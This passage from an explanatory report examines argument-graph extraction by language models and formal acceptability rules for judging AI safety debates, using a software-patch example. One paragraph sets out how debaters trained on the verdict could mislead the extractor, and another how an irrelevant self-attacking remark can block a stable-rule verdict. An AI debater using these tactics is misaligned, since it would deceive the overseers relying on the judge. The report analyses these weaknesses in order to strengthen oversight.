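With a plain prompt, the rankings were almost unrelated to the structure of the debate. With the best prompt, they matched it moderately, though less well on the two long acts. The correlation with that prompt was 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, 0.33 on the act with 39, and 0.28 on the act with 33. The graphs were also less accurate on the long acts, with F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.54, compared with 0.70 on the short act.

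Sanayei and colleagues tested how much a model relied on the order of the turns, using only Llama 3 70B. They shuffled the arguments but kept each one after those it depended on in the graph, so the relations, and therefore the correct ranking, stayed the same. With the best prompt, the model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*. It had been using the order of the turns to guess which argument responded to which, which works when debaters reply to the latest point but fails when one returns to a point from ten turns earlier.

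The correlation also varied with an argument's length and position. With the plain prompt on DebatePedia, it was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. Step-by-step prompting with three worked examples almost removed this difference, with every quarter between 0.63 and 0.69. The difference by position was harder to remove, since even with the best prompt the correlation was 0.41 for the earliest quarter of arguments and 0.72 for the next.

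However, the rankings test more than extraction. Models were prompted to consider logical strength as well as attacks and supports, but QuAD does not use the content of an argument. A model that ranked a well-evidenced argument above a feeble one with more supporters would score lower. The F1 of the graphs is the better guide, but part of its rise may come from learning the output format. On DebatePedia, Command R+ rose from 0.09 with one worked example to 0.72 with three, and on *Twelve Angry Men* it never produced a valid graph with one example. The researchers also say some models may have memorised the test material.

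The graphs were also simple. None contained a loop, and no argument targeted more than one other. The patch graph has both features, because d and e attack each other and d also attacks c.

All four models date from 2024. Larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, matched the best of the four on *Twelve Angry Men* but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, often because it ignored the required format. The 2026 studies test newer models on related tasks but do not repeat the ranking, and other models have since surpassed even the strongest they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Current models would probably score higher, but it is unclear by how much.

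### The commonest errors

Whether a model misses relations or invents them seems to depend a good deal on the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues told models to be cautious, which produced far more misses. Sanayei and colleagues did not, and GPT-4o, given no examples, found 75% of the relations in the DebatePedia debates, but only 36% of the relations it reported were correct. An overseer can therefore choose to some extent which error to risk. A missed attack may leave a bad argument accepted, and an invented one may cause a good argument to be rejected, so the better choice depends on how each error affects the verdict.

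Summarising a long transcript before extraction can also remove attacks. Cunningham and colleagues had models summarise two parliamentary debates and compared the graphs of the summaries with the graphs of the originals. The summaries preserved whether a proposal had net support or net opposition for only 19% to 53% of the proposals. A proposal to continue a programme of better regulation met slight net opposition in the full debate, but in Claude Haiku's summary it had three supporting arguments and one attack, and looked close to a consensus. Haiku also drew the graphs, so some of the difference may be extraction error. Some of its links are loose, such as counting a remark that the report responded to problems in the internal market as support for the regulation programme.

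None of these studies counts arrows drawn in the wrong direction as a separate error. Bhargava and colleagues avoid most such errors by requiring every arrow to run from a later statement to an earlier one, and Cunningham and colleagues do the same for arguments within a debate. This rule is sensible for replies, but it leaves out the arrow from d to e in the patch debate, as does the system built by Pirozelli and colleagues.

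Unstated premises are harder to score because there is no text to compare them with. Two annotators rated the implicit premises supplied by Pirozelli and colleagues' system at 2.86 out of 3, and its undercutting attacks at 2.90. These scores are high, but the texts were short textbook examples, and only eight contained an undercutter. In less orderly material, Pietroń and colleagues found that models had trouble with implicit criticism. Li and colleagues criticise benchmarks for favouring explicit, well-formed claims, so little can be inferred from published scores about how models handle other claims. The attack from c on b is one of these harder cases because it depends on an assumption B never stated.

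The same model may also draw different graphs of the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues saw considerable variation between runs and suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent. That could well improve the graph, but someone then has to judge which one is most coherent, and a formal rule was supposed to reduce the need for such judgments.

All the texts in these tests came from people trying to persuade, inform or teach other people. No published test appears to measure how well a model extracts an argument graph from text written to mislead the extractor, and Li and colleagues still list adversarial test suites among the field's needs. Debaters trained on the verdict would have a reason to write such text. A debater could exploit the extractor's known weaknesses by leaving its own weakest premise unstated, answering a point many turns late so that the extractor misses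 the connection, or opening an irrelevant remark with "however" so that it looks like an attack.

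## Choosing a rule for which arguments stand

Suppose the analyst's graph of the patch debate is correct: b attacks a, c attacks b, d attacks c, and d and e attack each other. The judge still has to decide which of the five arguments to accept. A rule for doing this is called an *acceptability semantics*. It takes a graph and returns one or more *extensions*, which are sets of arguments that a reader may accept together.

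The standard rules come from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignored the content of arguments and considered only which arguments attack which others. He wanted to make precise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two speakers from countries at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising their own. Neither is winning until one adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, that speaker wins.

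### Dung's definitions

Let S be a set of arguments.

- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks any argument in S, itself included.
- S *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. An argument with no attackers needs no help, so even the empty set defends it.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is *complete* if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
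- S is the *grounded extension* if it is the smallest complete set. Every graph has exactly one.
- S is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it. Every graph has at least one.
- S is a *stable extension* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. Some graphs have none.

Five arguments can form 32 sets, counting the empty set ∅. The definitions narrow them down like this:

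| Property | Sets in the patch debate that have it |
|---|---|
| Conflict-free | 13 sets, among them ∅, {a, d} and {a, c, e} |
| Admissible | ∅, {d}, {e}, {b, d}, {c, e}, {a, c, e} |
| Complete | ∅, {b, d}, {a, c, e} |
| Grounded | ∅ |
| Preferred | {b, d}, {a, c, e} |
| Stable | {b, d}, {a, c, e} |

The set {a, d} contains no conflict, but neither a nor d attacks b, so a has no defence against b and the set is not admissible. The set {d} is admissible because d attacks e back. It isn't complete, though, because d also attacks c and so defends b, which the set leaves out.

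The two preferred extensions are the two coherent readings of the evidence. If the log is accurate, Lee reviewed the final version, her review makes up for the gap in the tests, and argument a stands. If the email is accurate, nobody has checked the changed code, and argument b stands. A judge accepts an argument *credulously* if it belongs to at least one extension, and *sceptically* if it belongs to all of them, so under the preferred rule the judge can accept argument a credulously but not sceptically.

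### Building the grounded extension

Dung's *characteristic function* F takes a set of arguments and returns everything the set defends:

F(S) = {x : S defends x}

The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The first step gives the arguments with no attackers, the next adds the arguments they defend, and so on. A set defends everything its subsets defend, so no step removes an argument, and because the graph is finite, the set eventually stops growing.

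Every argument in the patch debate has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. Now give B one more turn, in which B adds argument f: the log entry predates the final version. This undercuts e, since a log entry can't show that Lee reviewed code that did not exist yet. A has no answer. The steps are now:

- F(∅) = {f}
- F({f}) = {d, f}
- F({d, f}) = {b, d, f}
- F({b, d, f}) = {b, d, f}

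Nothing attacks f, so the grounded extension includes it. It also includes d, because f attacks d's only attacker, e, and b, because d attacks b's only attacker, c. The resulting extension, {b, d, f}, attacks a, so the judge rejects a. It is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, so all three rules now give the same result.

*Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, describes the same calculation with labels. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are *out*, and out if at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is *undecided*. Without f, all five arguments are undecided. With f, each label determines the next, working back through the debate: f is in, e is out, d is in, c is out, b is in and a is out. The overseer can check this chain against the transcript in about a minute. Unlike a list of accepted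 arguments, the labels also distinguish an argument that has lost from one that is still in dispute.

Rejecting argument a does not mean the patch is unsafe, because argument b only undercuts a and nobody in this debate has offered evidence that the patch does harm.

### Where the rules disagree

On a finite graph without cycles, the grounded, preferred and stable rules all give the same single extension. The choice matters only when arguments attack each other in a circle, as d and e do. The grounded rule leaves d and e undecided, while the preferred rule gives each alternative as a separate extension.

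Different preferred extensions sometimes share an argument. Suppose two records contradict b's assumption that nobody has checked the module. One lists Lee as the only person who checked the final version, and the other lists only a Dr Ortiz. The records attack each other, and both attack b. One preferred extension contains a and the Lee record, and the other contains a and the Ortiz record. A judge who accepts whatever is in every preferred extension accepts a without accepting either record. Logicians call such an argument a *floating* conclusion. A judge who uses the grounded rule accepts none of these arguments.

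The case for accepting the floating conclusion is that somebody checked the code, whoever it was. But two records that disagree about who reviewed it may both be wrong, and the graph doesn't represent that possibility. An overseer about to change a login service might reasonably want to know which record is true before relying on either.

The results for an odd ring are harder to justify under any of the three rules. In a ring of three log files, each file contains a report that the next is corrupt, and the third reports that the first is. To accept the first file, the judge has to answer the attack from the third. Only the second file attacks the third, but the judge can't accept the first and second together because the first attacks the second. The same problem arises for every file, so none can be part of an admissible set. The grounded and preferred extensions are therefore empty, and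 no stable extension exists. With four files in the ring, the preferred rule lets the judge accept the first and third together, or the second and fourth. It is hard to see why one extra file should make this difference. A later rule, *CF2*, avoids it by not requiring defence inside a ring and taking as many arguments from the ring as can stand together without conflict. With three files, that gives three extensions of one file each.

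The stable rule can also fail when an argument attacks itself. Suppose someone adds a note to the patch debate whose only claim is that nobody should trust the note. A stable extension can't include the note, because the extension would then contain a conflict, and it can't leave the note out, because no other argument attacks the note. So the debate has no stable extension, even though the note has nothing to do with the patch.

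| Case | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch debate without f | ∅ | two extensions, a in one | the same two |
| Two records of who did the review | ∅ | two extensions, a in both | the same two |
| Three log files in a ring | ∅ | ∅ | none |
| Patch debate with f and the note | {b, d, f} | {b, d, f} | none |

This makes the stable rule a poor choice for debates. It gives a clear answer when it produces one, but a single irrelevant remark can leave the judge without a verdict, and a losing debater could make such a remark on purpose.

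### Who has to prove what

None of these rules covers what to do when the main claim is undecided. That depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the overseer has to settle before the debate.

Without f, the same graph and the same rule lead to opposite decisions, depending only on who has the burden of proof. If the company deploys a patch only when someone has shown it to be safe, A must get a into the grounded extension. A fails, so the company waits. If the company deploys unless someone sustains an objection, perhaps because attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch fixes, B must get b into the grounded extension. B also fails, so the patch goes out tonight. Once f is added, b is in the grounded extension and the company waits in both cases.

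Credulous acceptance is a much easier standard to meet, since a debater only has to present one coherent position that answers every attack. Meeting it may be enough to justify another day of testing. The standard can't settle the original patch debate, though, because a and b both meet it.

*Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, by Caminada and Podlaszewski, connects the grounded rule to the burden of proof. It describes a game between a proponent, who claims that an argument is in, and an opponent who keeps asking why. The proponent may answer that one argument is in because all its attackers are out, or that another is out because a particular attacker is in. The proponent may not use anything still in dispute as a reason. The opponent concedes a point only when its earlier concessions force it to. The paper states a theorem that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when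 the proponent can win some game of this kind.

In the patch debate without f, A claims that a is in because b is out, b is out because c is in, c is in because d is out, and d is out because e is in. Asked why e is in, A can only repeat that d is out, which the opponent hasn't conceded, so A is arguing in a circle and loses. With f, B can claim that b is in and trace it back through c, d and e to f. Since f has no attackers, the opponent has to concede that it is in, and then concede each claim in the chain back to b.

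However, some of those wins depend on the opponent's cooperation. Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, points out that the proponent of an argument in the grounded extension may have no strategy that guarantees a win. He also disliked that the proponent had to introduce the objections it then had to answer, which people rarely do except by mistake. In his revised game, the opponent raises the objections, and the proponent loses if any argument comes up twice. A proponent whose argument is in the grounded extension can now always win by choosing, at each turn, the available reply that entered the extension earliest. With this strategy, B's defence of b takes ten moves, twice the number of arguments it involves.

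A single loss in the revised game still doesn't prove that the proponent's argument fails, because the proponent may have chosen a bad reply when a good one was available. In an AI debate, A may likewise run out of answers because it played badly, so the judge should compute the extension from every argument in the transcript.

### The cost of computing a verdict

The time needed to compute the grounded extension grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, because each pass of the iteration adds at least one argument or ends the process. The other rules can require a search through combinations of arguments.

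| Question about an argument | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in at least one stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

For an NP-complete question, a program can quickly check a proposed "yes", but every known method of finding one takes exponential time on the worst graphs. For a coNP-complete question, a program can quickly check a proposed "no" instead. The last question in the table is probably harder still, because showing that an argument fails requires a preferred extension without it, and confirming that a set is preferred requires ruling out every larger admissible set. The number of preferred extensions can also grow exponentially with the number of disputes.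 A debate with 20 separate unresolved disputes like the one between d and e has 2²⁰ of them, just over a million.

These are worst cases, and modern software should easily handle a debate with a few dozen arguments and a handful of loops. *Strong admissibility revisited* shows that, even for the grounded rule, an older discussion game can take exponentially many steps to prove what Caminada's revised game proves in a linear number.

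A *solver*, a program that computes extensions exactly, should do this step rather than a language model. A current model would probably get the patch graph right, but if it reads the arguments while applying the rule, their tone, length and order can affect the verdict, which the rule was meant to prevent. A solver receives only letters and arrows and returns the same answer every time, and the overseer can check a grounded extension by hand. Language models can still draw the graph, as they do in ARGUS.

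### What the letters and arrows leave out

Dung's rules can accept arguments that cannot all be true, even when the graph looks complete. Suppose the patch debate contains three more pieces of evidence. According to the build server, the team finished the final version on Tuesday. According to Lee's calendar, she did her only review on Monday. According to a sign-off form, Lee reviewed the final version. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. An analyst who looks for conflicts one pair at a time draws no arrows between them, so the grounded, preferred and stable rules each accept all three.

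*Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems* restates two requirements, first proposed by Caminada and Amgoud, that would catch this. *Consistency* requires that the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation. *Closure* (the paper calls it "closeness") requires that if the accepted conclusions include all the premises of a strict rule, they also include its conclusion. It follows strictly from the build server and the calendar that Lee did not review the final version. Closure requires the judge to accept that too, but it contradicts the sign-off form. Caminada and Amgoud found that several published systems violated closure, and that a user who filled in the missing inferences could end up with a contradiction.

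One fix is to treat every valid inference of classical logic as a strict rule. Any two of the three pieces of evidence then combine into an argument against the third. The grounded rule no longer accepts any of them, and the preferred rule gives three extensions, each containing two of the pieces. These results seem right, since at least one piece must be wrong and nothing shows which.

In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In Caminada's example, John says there is sugar in the coffee, Mary says there isn't, and a forecaster predicts rain. Together, John's and Mary's statements yield an argument that it will not rain, which keeps the forecast out of the grounded extension. The forecast is accepted under the preferred rule, but not if John and Mary each also say they are unreliable. Caminada warns that malicious people could feed a robot such statements to disable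 its reasoning. He proposes discarding every argument that contains contradictory conclusions before applying the rule, and proves that consistency and closure still hold. Discarding arguments that attack themselves sounds similar but can violate closure.

An overseer can't test either requirement on a graph that shows each argument only as a letter. She needs to see the arguments' premises and conclusions, which is a practical reason to heed Prakken and de Winter's warning against drawing graphs directly from ordinary language.

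### Whether people reason this way

When an overseer relies on a formal verdict, it helps if the rule behind it agrees with how careful people judge simple cases. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this on 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Participants read six sets of three arguments. In one set, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The second is that the battery works because someone changed it today. The third is that nobody changed the battery because the garage was closed today.

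Participants rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 when they had seen only that argument, 4.0 after the attack, and 5.2 after the reply to the attack. All of Dung's rules accept the first argument once the reply is added, which fits the rise from 4.0 to 5.2, but the rating did not return to 5.9.

In a second study, with 47 people, some participants saw a floating version in which two arguments attacked the objection and also each other. Confidence recovered about as well as in the simple version, which Rahwan and colleagues took as support for the preferred rule over the grounded one. They also quote the philosopher John Horty, who had noticed, without doing a formal survey, that most people were suspicious of the floating conclusion when he showed them such a case.

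But people may not have understood the arguments as forming the graph the experimenters intended. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the same arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the intended one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought the arguments attacked each other. If the objection and the reply attack each other, the grounded rule leaves the first argument undecided even in the simple version, and the comparison between the rules no longer works.

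Cramer and Guillaume wrote clearer arguments and gave them to 130 students, who judged them alone, discussed them in small groups and then judged them again. For the two arguments in the floating case on which the preferred and grounded rules disagree, the preferred rule matched 100% of responses when the arguments cited scientific publications, 97.5% when they concerned a calculation tool, and 67.5% when they cited news reports. In the scientific version, two laboratories reject a claim that amylase is not an enzyme and disagree only about whether it is biologically active. Their agreement that amylase is an enzyme gave readers a good reason to accept the floating conclusion, but the graph does not show that agreement.

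Twenty-five of the 130 students saw a ring of three arguments that all attacked a fourth, which attacked a fifth. CF2 matched 56% of responses to the last two arguments, while the grounded and preferred rules matched 12%.

*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) reports a different ranking from a larger range of graphs. In the study, 61 students judged stories about buried treasure in which islanders called one another untrustworthy. The students saw the text along with the graphs, of which there were twelve, each with three to eight arguments. CF2 predicted 75.5% of responses, the grounded rule 75.0% and the preferred rule 68.4%, compared with 33% by chance. These averages combine two groups of students. Some followed a simple strategy that the grounded rule predicted very well, and others followed a more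 demanding one that was mostly closer to CF2. The ranking may also differ from the earlier study's because of the material, since two people who call each other liars give a listener some reason to doubt both.

When people judge arguments, subject matter can completely outweigh structure. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren gave each of 161 online participants one of eight short texts. In the basic version, two speakers disagree and there is a reason to trust the second more, so the theory favours the second speaker. The extended version adds an argument that cancels this advantage, so the theory no longer favours either speaker.

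| Topic | Basic version: sided with the second speaker | Extended version: could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Political debate | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Buying a car | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Romantic relationship | 68.8% | 16.0% |

Most participants followed the theory except in the extended romance text, where 48% sided with the first speaker. The basic weather and car texts had the same logical form, but 45% of readers could not decide about the weather, compared with 32% for the car. One explained that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." A judge working from the graph would miss this sensible objection because nobody in the text had raised it. With only about 20 readers per text, differences of this size could be due to chance.

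*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, by Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, again found the incomplete recovery that Rahwan and colleagues had reported. Its three experiments involved 390 volunteers. In the first, a close repeat of the original, confidence was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and the reply. Showing all three arguments at once made little difference to the final rating. Explaining the general principles beforehand raised ratings overall but did not remove the gap.

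Some researchers cite the gap as evidence that an argument with fewer attackers is stronger, even when every attack has been answered, and they build this into rules that give arguments numerical strengths. Prakken and de Winter had suggested that the gap arises because hearing one objection makes people suspect there are others. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues could not rule this out. They also doubt that findings about how people argue can settle how a judge should evaluate arguments, at least until someone explains why human behavior should guide the judge.

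## Weighing arguments by strength

Under Dung's rules, every attack an analyst draws counts in full, whether it comes from an official record or a rumour. In the five-argument patch debate, the grounded rule leaves everything undecided because the email (d) and the review log (e) attack each other, and the graph cannot record a reason to trust one more than the other. A judge may also want to compare arguments that have the same status, for instance to decide which of several undefeated objections to investigate first.

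The judge can account for differences in strength in two ways. The judge can rank the arguments, ignore attacks by weaker arguments on stronger ones, and then apply Dung's rules as before. Or the judge can score each argument, lowering the score for attacks on it and raising it for support.

### Attacks that fail

*On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (Amgoud and Cayrol, 2013) adds a preference ordering to Dung's graph. An attack by X on Y fails if the judge strictly prefers Y to X. The judge deletes the failed attacks and computes the extension from the remaining attacks.

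| Judge's ranking | Attacks that fail | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | ∅ |
| d above e | e on d | {b, d} |
| e above d | d on e | {a, c, e} |
| c above d, d above e | d on c, e on d | {a, c, d} |

A single preference is enough to settle the debate. If the judge trusts the log more than the email, no attack on e succeeds, so e defeats d. That leaves c undefeated, so c defeats b and a is accepted. If the judge trusts the email more, d defeats both e and c, so b is accepted and a is rejected.

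In the last row, the judge accepts two incompatible statements, that Lee reviewed the code as the patch changes it (the premise of c) and that she reviewed only an earlier version (d). Amgoud and Cayrol's definition allows this because it does not count a failed attack as a conflict. Modgil and Prakken call that treatment conceptually wrong, because a preference can stop someone from using an attack but cannot make incompatible statements compatible. They therefore require that no accepted argument attack another, even unsuccessfully. That requirement rules out {a, c, d}, but it also leaves this graph with no grounded extension, because even the empty set defends both c and d.

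The trouble arises because the five-argument graph leaves out the arrow from c's premise to d. If the judge ranks that premise above d as well, its attack succeeds and d is rejected. *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022) compares four methods of handling failed attacks, the most common of which is to delete them. Another method reverses them, which here would make c attack d and have the same effect.

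A ranking can also lead a judge to accept a claim despite an unanswered objection. Under Amgoud and Cayrol's definition, a judge impressed by 400 passing tests could rank a above b and accept a immediately. But the number of tests is irrelevant if none covers the login module. ASPIC+ prevents this, because rankings don't affect undercutting attacks such as b.

### Ranking values

In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon derives the preferences from the values that arguments promote. In his example, one person wants to raise income tax because it promotes equality, and another opposes the increase because they believe enterprise deserves reward. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still think it matters less than their own. A *value-based framework* gives each argument a value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails only if the audience ranks the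 target's value above the attacker's.

Suppose attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch fixes. A argues for deploying tonight to protect accounts, and B argues for waiting because a faulty patch would lock customers out. These two arguments attack each other. A company deploys if it ranks security above availability and waits if it ranks them the other way. The overseer can legitimately choose this ranking, and she can write it down before the debate starts.

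Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it is accepted however the audience ranks the values. Suppose X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X, where X and Y promote security and Z promotes availability. If availability ranks higher, Y's attack on Z fails, so Z is accepted. If security ranks higher, Z's attack on X fails, so X defeats Y and Z is still accepted. Audiences with opposite priorities can therefore agree on Z, although the grounded and preferred rules would accept none of the three arguments if values were ignored.

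A ranking of values doesn't resolve the conflict between the email and the log. Each debater claims that its record is accurate, so both arguments promote the same value. Both attacks therefore succeed, and the loop remains. To break it, the judge needs evidence about which record is more reliable.

### Strength as a number

A gradual semantics usually works on a *bipolar* graph, which has supports as well as attacks. Each argument x has a *base strength* τ(x) between 0 and 1, which is its strength before any other argument is considered. The semantics computes a final strength σ(x) from τ(x) and the final strengths of x's attackers and supporters. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a semantics of this general kind and stresses that strength measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, not the probability that the argument is true.

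Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced the widely used rule *DF-QuAD*. It improves on QuAD, the formula that Sanayei and colleagues used for their reference rankings, in which a very weak supporter could cause a sudden jump in strength. DF-QuAD first combines the attackers b₁, …, bₙ of x into one number:

v⁻ = 1 − (1 − σ(b₁)) × … × (1 − σ(bₙ))

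It combines the supporters into v⁺ in the same way, and either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. Two attackers of strength 0.5 therefore have a combined strength of 0.75. The final strength is:

- σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x)(v⁻ − v⁺) if v⁻ ≥ v⁺
- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x))(v⁺ − v⁻) if v⁺ > v⁻

The calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the main claim. Take the patch debate before A mentions the log, so that d attacks c, c attacks b and b attacks a, and give every argument a base strength of 0.5:

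- d has no attackers, so σ(d) = 0.5.
- σ(c) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- σ(b) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375
- σ(a) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.3125

### What the pass mark does

A judge needs a threshold to turn these strengths into a verdict. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) present ArgLLM, a system in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. ArgLLM counts the claim as true if its strength is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose as suitable for the task and did not tune.

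The next table follows the debate turn by turn, with every base strength at 0.5.

| Last turn | σ(a) | σ(b) | Grounded rule | Pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.25 | 0.5 | rejects a | a fails |
| c | 0.375 | 0.25 | accepts a | a fails |
| d | 0.3125 | 0.375 | rejects a | a fails |

After c, nobody has answered Lee's review, so the grounded rule accepts a, but a still falls short of the pass mark. Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that with a base strength of 0.5 the formula reduces to 0.5 + 0.5(v⁺ − v⁻). A claim without supporters therefore falls below 0.5 whenever an attacker has any strength left, and no attacker ever drops to zero if every base strength is 0.5. Ten separate arguments as strong as Lee's review, all attacking b, would raise a only to 0.4998.

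A judge who applied this rule to a graph with only attacks would reject every claim that anyone had objected to. Comparing a with b would work better here, because a is stronger than b exactly when the grounded rule accepts a.

Adding a supporting argument changes the result. Suppose A points out that the patch ran for a day on a copy of the login service without a fault, and this argument also has strength 0.5. With d still unanswered, v⁺ is 0.5 and v⁻ is 0.375, so a rises to 0.5625 and passes. The new evidence has outweighed B's objection, although nobody has rebutted it. Sometimes that is right, but a day without faults may be weak evidence against a rare failure in code that nobody has checked.

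A higher base strength can have the same effect. Without the supporter, argument a ends at 0.625 times its base strength, so it passes if it starts above 0.8. A judge who starts out fairly sure that the patch is safe will therefore decide for deployment from the same graph.

An argument's effect also shrinks with its distance from the claim. In this chain, raising d from 0 to 1 lowers a only from 0.375 to 0.25, because each step halves the change. Under the grounded rule, adding d reverses the verdict. With numerical strengths, proof that Lee reviewed the wrong version has only a small effect on a, even though the whole defence of a depends on her review.

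### Graphs with loops

Once A mentions the log, d and e attack each other, and DF-QuAD's calculation has nowhere to start. The *quadratic energy* model, which Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains in detail, can handle this. It adds up strengths instead of multiplying:

- E(x) = the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths
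- h(z) = z²/(1 + z²) if z is positive, and 0 otherwise
- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x))h(E(x)) − τ(x)h(−E(x))

In a graph with a loop, every argument starts at its base strength and moves continuously towards the value the last formula gives, which changes as the other strengths change. The process ends when the strengths stop changing. In the full patch debate, each of the five arguments has exactly one attacker. If their base strengths are equal, their strengths change together and settle at about 0.42, a tie that corresponds to the empty grounded extension.

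If the judge trusts the log more and raises the base strength of e to 0.7, the strength of a rises from 0.424 to 0.426. If the judge raises the base strength of d to 0.7 instead, the strength of a falls to 0.418. Expressing the same judgement as a preference would have settled the grounded verdict.

Nobody has proved that strengths in the quadratic energy model always settle. Potyka reports that they settled on many large random graphs with loops, though they sometimes rose and fell first, and that no counterexample was known. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018) proves that they settle if no argument has more than one incoming arrow, which is true of the patch debate. Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only graphs without loops, but doing that here would leave out a real conflict.

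Even without loops, the two rules can disagree. For example, a claim might have a base strength of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and two attackers of strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the attackers combine to 0.75, so the claim passes with 0.525. Under quadratic energy, they add up to 1, so it fails with 0.48. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) criticize both rules. In DF-QuAD, one supporter of strength 1 cancels any number of attackers of strength 1. In quadratic energy, only the difference between the sums matters, so 102 attackers against 100 supporters lower a claim's strength as much as two attackers against none.

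### Where the numbers come from

Both formulas take the base strengths as given, and even setting them all to 0.5 can decide the outcome. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must choose how fast to feed a patient. With every base strength at 0.5, fast feeding beats slow by 0.505 to 0.5. If the patient ranks safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, and those arguments start at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, slow feeding wins by 0.54 to 0.45. The paper's method derives base strengths from such a ranking, so a person only has to put the arguments in order and say where one matters much more than another.

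Weights can also come from track records. Potyka suggests using the share of a source's past statements that were true, after adding some imaginary successes and failures so that a short record doesn't count for too much. A source that was right five times and wrong twice gets 6/9, or about 0.67, if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added, and about 0.56 if ten of each are added. An overseer could do this for the review log if someone had audited its past entries.

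Systems built on language models often use a model to score the arguments. ArgLLM prompts the model to estimate how likely an argument is to be valid, considering both its truth and how well it supports or refutes its target. Freedman and colleagues admit that such ratings are "quite subjective". *ARGORA* (2026) averages a model's scores for relevance, evidence and logic, and prompts the model to treat 0.5 as the baseline and keep most scores between 0.30 and 0.70.

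When a model supplies the base strengths, its direct judgement again influences the verdict. Confident prose or the word "expert" can lead it to give c too high a score, and the formula carries that bias through to the result. The claim's own base strength matters most. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a claim that the authorities in Spain once banned Kepler's works. It has a supporter of strength 0.85 and an attacker of strength 0.70, and its final strength is 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. From a neutral start of 0.5 it would have reached 0.575, so most of its lead over 0.5 came from the model's initial score. Han and colleagues also found that the accuracy of their debate method fell from 78.4% to 74.8% when they replaced the model's initial score for the answer with 0.5.

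The scores can be unreliable. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes how models tend to favour particular numbers whatever they are scoring, and cites evidence that small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the scoring rubric, shift the results. Raising the base strength of argument *a* from 0.78 to 0.82 would change the verdict in the four-argument patch debate.

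### Whether visible numbers are enough

Freedman and colleagues reply that a user can see these numbers and contest them. In one of their examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a base strength of 0.9. A user noticed the fallacy in that argument and lowered its base strength to 0.5, which corrected the verdict. They also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base strength of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of an argument on the other side never increases it. Rewriting a prompt to correct a direct verdict offers no such guarantee.

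This is an advantage over direct judgement, but the guarantee covers only the direction of the change. Suppose the overseer discovers that someone forged the email, and sets d, the only reply to Lee's review, to 0. In the four-argument debate, a rises from 0.3125 to 0.375, which is still below the pass mark, so the system still advises against deployment.

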